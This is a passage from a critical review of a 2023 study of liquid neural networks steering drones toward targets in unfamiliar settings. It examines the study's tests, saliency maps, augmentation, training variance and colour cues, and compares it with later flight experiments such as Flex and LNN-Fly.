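With this rule, the hike becomes the original task repeated three times, and the results support this. If each leg had the same chance of success as a flight on the Urban Lawn, the CfC would complete 0.90³, or 73%, of its hikes and the LSTM 0.625³, or 24%. They actually completed 70% and 30%. The hike shows that the CfC can repeat a short flight reliably, but it adds little evidence that any network can plan a longer one. In the simulated hike of 2021, by contrast, Vorbach and colleagues presented moving from one marker to the next as part of what a network had to learn, and the best network completed 30%.

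The rule could also disadvantage a network that flew correctly to a chair but whose saliency map had no single bright patch, because the rule would not fire and the hike would stop there. The GRU-ODE and the temporal convolution reached the first chair in fewer than 45% of runs and never reached the second.

Chahine and colleagues give contradictory descriptions of the weather during the hike. They write that it took place in "extremely bright sunlight", with glare on the chairs, and a few sentences later that the day was cloudy. The difference matters because they present the glare as one of the test's main difficulties.

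In another demonstration, the researchers placed three chairs in a triangle with 10-metre sides and changed the rule so that the drone turned 120 degrees to the right at each chair. The CfC flew four laps, reaching 12 chairs, before they stopped it. They conclude that it could continue indefinitely, but a network that fails on one leg in ten would still complete 12 legs in a row 28% of the time.

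### A moving chair and altered images

For the moving-target test, the researchers carried the chair around a figure-of-eight course with checkpoints 5 metres apart and counted how many the drone reached while following it. The CfC averaged 8.8 checkpoints and the LSTM 5.8. The averages exclude runs in which the drone never began to follow the chair, so they measure how long a network keeps up once it has started following.

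The omitted runs matter most on a sports field with strong wind and glaring sun, where only the CfC, the NCP and the LSTM ever began to follow the chair. Once they started, the two liquid networks followed it only marginally longer than the LSTM. The CfC started following it more than twice as often as either of the other two, but the NCP had no such advantage over the LSTM.

The last test used recordings of ten flights, five from the woods and five from an urban site. The researchers altered the images by adding noise or changing the brightness, contrast or colour saturation. They ran the original and altered versions through each network, added up the velocity commands to get two flight paths, and measured the distance between the end points. They used only the first 40% of each recording, because the recorded images could not change to match a new path.

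The CfC's path moved least under all four kinds of change. The NCP's path also moved little except when the saturation changed, and the LSTM came next after the liquid networks. But the test measures consistency rather than correct steering, so a network that ignored the camera and always commanded the same speed would get a perfect score. The LSTM did well here but scored 27.5% on the patio, another case in which results on recorded images predicted live flight poorly.

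Later projects have tried liquid networks under other flying conditions. Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, trained them in a simulator with realistic three-dimensional scenes, aiming to fly them on a real quadrotor. A separate group, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LNN-Fly*, worked on avoiding obstacles when camera images are out of date or control commands are irregularly timed. That is a different problem from unfamiliar scenery, so their work does not independently repeat the 2023 tests.

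## What explains the results

The training data may explain much of the networks' success in new places. But every network had the same training data, so the data alone can't explain why the liquid networks did better than the others. Their lead could be due to the liquid equation, the wiring, the tuning or chance, among other things.

A liquid network's weights stay fixed after training, and only its neurons' response speed varies with the input, as Zong, Bierly and colleagues explain in *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025). The popular explanation in *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, MIT EECS's announcement of the 2023 study, is therefore wrong. It credits liquid networks with parameters that can change over time and contrasts them with networks that "only learn during the training phase".

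### The authors' explanation

Chahine and colleagues give two reasons for the liquid networks' success. The first is that the networks are dynamic causal models, a claim that rests on Proposition 1. The second is that training a liquid network pushes the convolutional layers in front of it towards features that matter for the task.

A recurrent network of any kind can shape its visual layers in this way. Let w be a weight in the convolutional layers, z the 128 numbers that those layers produce, y the velocity command and L the loss. For a single image, training adjusts w according to

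∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂z · ∂z/∂w

The middle factor, ∂y/∂z, is how strongly the command depends on each of the 128 numbers. It comes from the recurrent network, so an LSTM and a liquid network send different corrections back to the same visual layers. The formula doesn't imply that a liquid network's corrections favour the chair over the trees, and the evidence that they do comes from saliency maps.

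### How VisualBackProp makes a saliency map

The researchers used VisualBackProp, a method that Mariusz Bojarski and colleagues devised for self-driving cars. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of small images called feature maps, one for each learned filter. VisualBackProp combines them in four steps:

1. Run the camera image through the convolutional layers and average each layer's feature maps into a single map.
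2. Take the averaged map from the last layer and enlarge it to the size of the map from the layer before.
3. Multiply the two maps pixel by pixel.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next map back, and repeat until the first layer.

A pixel is bright only if every layer responded strongly there, because the layers' responses are multiplied together. If three layers respond to the chair at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its brightness is 0.36. A reflection with responses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 has a brightness of about 0.07.

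The method doesn't use the recurrent network or the velocity command. Two drones with identical convolutional layers would produce identical maps for the same image, even if one flew to the chair and the other flew away. The averaging also gives every filter equal weight, including any filter whose output the recurrent network doesn't use. So the map shows which parts of the image the convolutional layers respond to, and these may differ from the parts that affect the drone's steering.

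Chahine and colleagues inspected the maps by eye and report that the target stood out more clearly in the liquid networks' maps from the start of the flight. They attribute the difference to the recurrent networks, because all the convolutional layers had the same design. But they also tuned the learning rate separately for each network design, and training is partly random, so either could have contributed.

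A more direct test would be to freeze the liquid network's visual layers and train an LSTM on top of them, then do the reverse. If better visual layers explain the liquid networks' advantage, the LSTM should perform better with them too.

Another reason for caution is that a saliency map can look convincing without depending much on what a network has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, and some popular saliency methods still produced almost the same maps. They did not test VisualBackProp, so their result does not show that the drone maps are wrong.

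### When the map and the flight disagree

Chahine and colleagues illustrate two flights in which the LSTM's visual layers detected the chair but the drone still lost it. They suggest that something in the surroundings interfered with the network, or that the recurrent part had not learned to use what the visual layers represented. They think the same mismatch might explain why the LSTM sometimes flew to the wrong object.

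These flights weaken the argument from saliency maps. If the LSTM's visual layers had found the chair, worse visual layers cannot be the whole reason it failed. The authors reply that liquid networks have a "stronger alignment" between perception and control. Their evidence is that liquid networks carried out the task more reliably, but that is the result the alignment is supposed to explain.

Researchers could move the chair and the trees separately within an image and record how much each move changes the turning command. This would measure alignment without counting successful flights.

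### Augmentation and synthetic flights

The researchers trained the networks on the pilot's recordings and on synthetic flights made from single photographs. To make a synthetic flight, a program cropped a photograph so that the target was near the edge, then moved the crop until the target was in the centre. As the crop moved, the program shrank it and enlarged the result to full size, so the target appeared to come closer. The researchers also changed the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of each training sequence by random amounts, and added noise to every image.

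A formula supplied the commands for these sequences:

turning command = 0.01 × the target's horizontal distance from the centre, in pixels

The command was 0.5 when the chair was 50 pixels off centre and 0.1 when it was 10 pixels off. The vertical command followed the same rule. The forward command was proportional to the size of the crop, so it fell as the crop shrank and the target grew. For 20% to 35% of each sequence, the target stayed in the centre and the command was zero, which taught the drone to stop.

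These sequences made the training set more than 2.5 times as large. They also included examples of what to do when the chair is well off centre, which was the main thing missing from the pilot's recordings. Any network that learned what to do in that situation could approach the chair wherever its visual layers could find it. That may be why even the LSTM and the ODE-RNN succeeded on more than 80% of flights in the Alternative Woods.

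The crops are less useful for teaching a network to distinguish the chair from its background. Within one synthetic flight, the chair and the trees behind it shift and enlarge in the image by exactly the same amount, so a network that steered by the trees could fit the same commands. In a real approach, the chair enlarges faster than the trees. The synthetic data can break this correlation only by using many photographs with different backgrounds.

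Chahine and colleagues report that augmentation drastically improved the saliency maps of all the networks. They argue that it was not enough for robust control in new places, because other networks were trained with the same augmentation and still failed. That is a fair argument that augmentation alone does not explain the difference in performance between designs. But the liquid networks might need augmentation just as much as the others do. Flight tests of every design, trained with and without it, would show whether they do.

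### Selection, wiring and missing rivals

For each design, the researchers used an automated search to try 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the network with the lowest combined training and validation loss. That loss is calculated from recorded data, and in the 2021 tests such scores were a poor predictor of live flight. The researchers could therefore have discarded an LSTM or a liquid network that would have flown better.

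Differences between training runs could also matter. Suppose that success rates vary between runs of the same design with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Comparing one network of each design then adds an uncertainty of √2 × 15, or about 21 points. Combined with the 11 points due to the limited number of flights, the standard error of the patio comparison becomes

√(21² + 11²) ≈ 24 points

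If scores varied between training runs of the same design with a standard deviation of 15 points, the CfC's 40-point lead over the LSTM would amount to about 1.7 standard errors instead of 3.6, and chance could plausibly produce it. The 15 points are an assumption, but the calculation shows why training each design several times would be more informative than flying the same two networks more often.

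The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the liquid equation from that of the sparse wiring, which both liquid networks had. In the other 2023 paper on CfCs, which studied low-rank and sparse connections, CfCs with fewer parameters could outperform fully connected ones under changed conditions, so some of the advantage on the drones might come from the wiring. Testing an LSTM with similarly sparse connections would help to separate the two effects.

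The 2023 study did not compare liquid networks with a transformer, the design behind most large language models, or with a vision model pretrained on a large collection of images. Its results are therefore evidence that liquid networks are more robust than other small networks trained on a limited set of flights, but not that they are more robust than modern vision models in general.

### The colour red

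A drone could do well in many of the tests by flying towards the largest red area. None of the image changes in training turned red into another colour, so colour remained a reliable cue.

The patio partly tests this explanation because it had other red chairs. The CfC usually reached the correct chair, which would be hard for a network that treated all red objects alike. But a network that steered toward the largest red area could also reach the correct chair if that chair filled more of the picture than the others.

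*Flex*, a later project by Chahine, Quach and colleagues (2024), shows how easily a controller can come to depend on a single target. The team trained simulated drones to follow written instructions such as "Fly to the red ball". Drones trained only with the red ball flew to it whenever it was present, whatever the instruction. Training with both a red and a blue ball gave clearly better results. These controllers were not liquid networks, but the 2023 networks also finished their training on a single target, the red chair.

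Testing each network on a blue chair of the same make and a red box of about the same size would show how much it relies on colour and shape. Colour alone would not explain why the liquid networks did better, since the LSTM had the same red chair as its target.

### Lechner's work on data and scale

Lechner was lead author of a study of the same general problem in cars, *Are All Vision Models Created Equal?* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used about five hours of summer and winter driving data to train 21 vision models to steer. They then ran each model 200 times in each of five conditions, in a simulator built from real recordings, and counted how often the car left the road.

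| Vision model | Crashes in summer and winter (400 runs) | Crashes in fall, spring and at night (600 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| gMLP-S, the best model | 0 | 88 (15%) |
| Average of 12 patch-based models | 0 | 169 (28%) |
| Average of 9 convolutional models | 0 | 172 (29%) |
| ResNet18, the worst model | 0 | 239 (40%) |

Patch-based models, such as vision transformers, divide an image into tiles before processing it. On average, they crashed almost exactly as often as convolutional models. Lechner and colleagues conclude that success in new conditions requires further research, "for instance, on data diversity rather than the model architecture".

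The experiment supports only part of that conclusion. The researchers did not train the same model on both more and less varied data, so they did not measure the effect of data diversity. The broad family of model made little difference, but individual models ranged from 88 crashes to 239.

Model size may account for some of this variation. In four of the patch-based designs (ViT, Swin, gMLP and FNet), the "small" version crashed less often than the "tiny" one. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2024) make size their main conclusion in *Overparametrization helps offline-to-online generalization of closed-loop control from pixels*. This paper has the same six authors as the earlier one and a nearly identical abstract, but they now name scale as the strongest factor in new conditions, "regardless of the choice of the model architecture". They expect robotics to use larger and larger models.

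This emphasis differs from that of the 2023 drone paper, which has a section headed "Choice of models matters for OOD generalization" (OOD means "out of distribution"). Lechner, Hasani, Amini and Rus co-wrote both. The findings can be compatible, because the driving study tested no liquid or other recurrent networks, and its 2022 version suggests adding continuous-time recurrent networks in future work. A liquid network might be the best choice when a drone cannot carry a large model. But the driving results are a reason to test the effects of data and model size before attributing a liquid network's performance to its equation.

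Work outside the group supports both data and architecture as explanations. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider et al. (2024) studied controllers that learn by trial and error using a predictive model of their surroundings. They found that data diversity and network architecture contributed most to success in new conditions, and that pretrained vision models generalized no better than ones trained from scratch. So a pretrained network would not necessarily have beaten the liquid networks in 2023.

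Liquid AI has since moved away from the equations used to fly the drones. Its LFM2 language models combine short convolutions, controlled by input-dependent gates, with the attention layers used in transformers. They use neither the LTC equation nor the CfC formula.

### Later flight tests

Quach and colleagues produced the most relevant new measurements. They built a simulator from 430 phone photographs of an indoor flight room, using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of small coloured blobs. The drone had to approach a target, stop, and turn left if the target was red or right if it was blue. After training only in simulation, the networks flew a real drone, first in the same room and then on a campus lawn.

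Three 34-neuron CfCs learned from the same flight paths, but from images sampled at different rates. The only other model in the comparison was an LSTM.

| Network | Training images per second | Simulated room | Real room | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, varied rate | 1 to 10 | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| CfC, 3 Hz | 3 | 79% | 55% | Not tested |
| CfC, 9 Hz | 9 | 64% | 55% | Not tested |
| LSTM | 3 | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

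The fairest comparison is between the LSTM and the CfC that trained at the same rate. They performed similarly in the simulated room, but in the real one the CfC succeeded on 22 of 40 flights and the LSTM on 5, a gap of about four standard errors. This is good evidence that the CfC's advantage in 2023 was not specific to one training run. However, the LSTM here was about 25 times as large, so size could have contributed.

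The lawn result is harder to interpret because the CfC flown there had trained at varied rates and the LSTM at a fixed rate, so both the network and the training data differed. Quach and colleagues say an LSTM cannot handle irregular timing, but they could have given it the time since the last image as an extra input.

The same study also shows that changing the sampling rate of the training data could remove almost all of the liquid network's advantage. In an earlier test with simpler graphics, each network flew a simulated course of up to 100 checkpoints, receiving three images a second. The CfC trained at that rate averaged 83.4 checkpoints, while the one trained at nine images a second averaged 2.3, little better than the LSTM's 1.4.

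In the *Flex* project, Chahine and colleagues took a different approach to unfamiliar scenery. They used a large pretrained model of images and text without retraining it, and trained only a small controller on its output. The controller had no liquid neurons and no memory of earlier images. After training in one simulated scene, it flew a real drone on a campus to new targets, including a star and a cardboard man in a wig. Liquid networks are therefore not necessary for this kind of transfer, but they need much less computing power. *Flex* needed a base station connected by Wi-Fi, and its most detailed models produced only about one command a second. The project did not compare its controllers with a liquid network.

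*LNN-Fly*, by Huang and colleagues, provides independent evidence about timing. Their drone avoids obstacles with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, so colour and most changes of scenery are irrelevant. They trained their modified CfC, a standard CfC and an LSTM at 30 updates a second, then compared them in simulation. The table gives the number of successes in 20 flights.

| Test condition | LNN-Fly | Standard CfC | LSTM |
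|---|---|---|---|
| 30 updates a second, new sensor data each time | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 updates a second, new sensor data every fifth time | 18 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 updates a second, new sensor data each time | 12 | 10 | Failed |

All three networks succeeded in every test under normal timing, but the liquid networks did better than the LSTM when the timing changed. In the slowest test, LNN-Fly's successes fell from 12 to 5 when the researchers made it assume the usual interval between updates. The modified network completed all 20 real flights in an indoor corridor, but the researchers did not fly the LSTM there.

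Timing is unlikely to explain the patio result, because the LSTM ran on the same onboard computer in the woods and almost matched the CfC there. But timing could have helped the CfC in 2023 too, since the CfC's formula includes the time between images.

Other papers repeat the claims about liquid networks without testing them in flight. Zong and colleagues take their conclusions about new conditions from earlier studies, and their own examples involve motion capture, artificial waves and intensive-care patients. Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues (2026), in *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?*, list continuous-time networks among causal approaches to navigation, but their own robot uses a causal diagram with named variables instead. These papers show that the idea has spread but should not count as further evidence for it.

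Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of AI safety at Imperial College London, called the 2023 performance "remarkable" in the MIT EECS announcement. He expected the approach to make robots more reliable "if these results are confirmed in other experiments". Quach and colleagues provide some of that confirmation with newly trained networks and a new task, but four of the five authors also worked on the 2023 paper.
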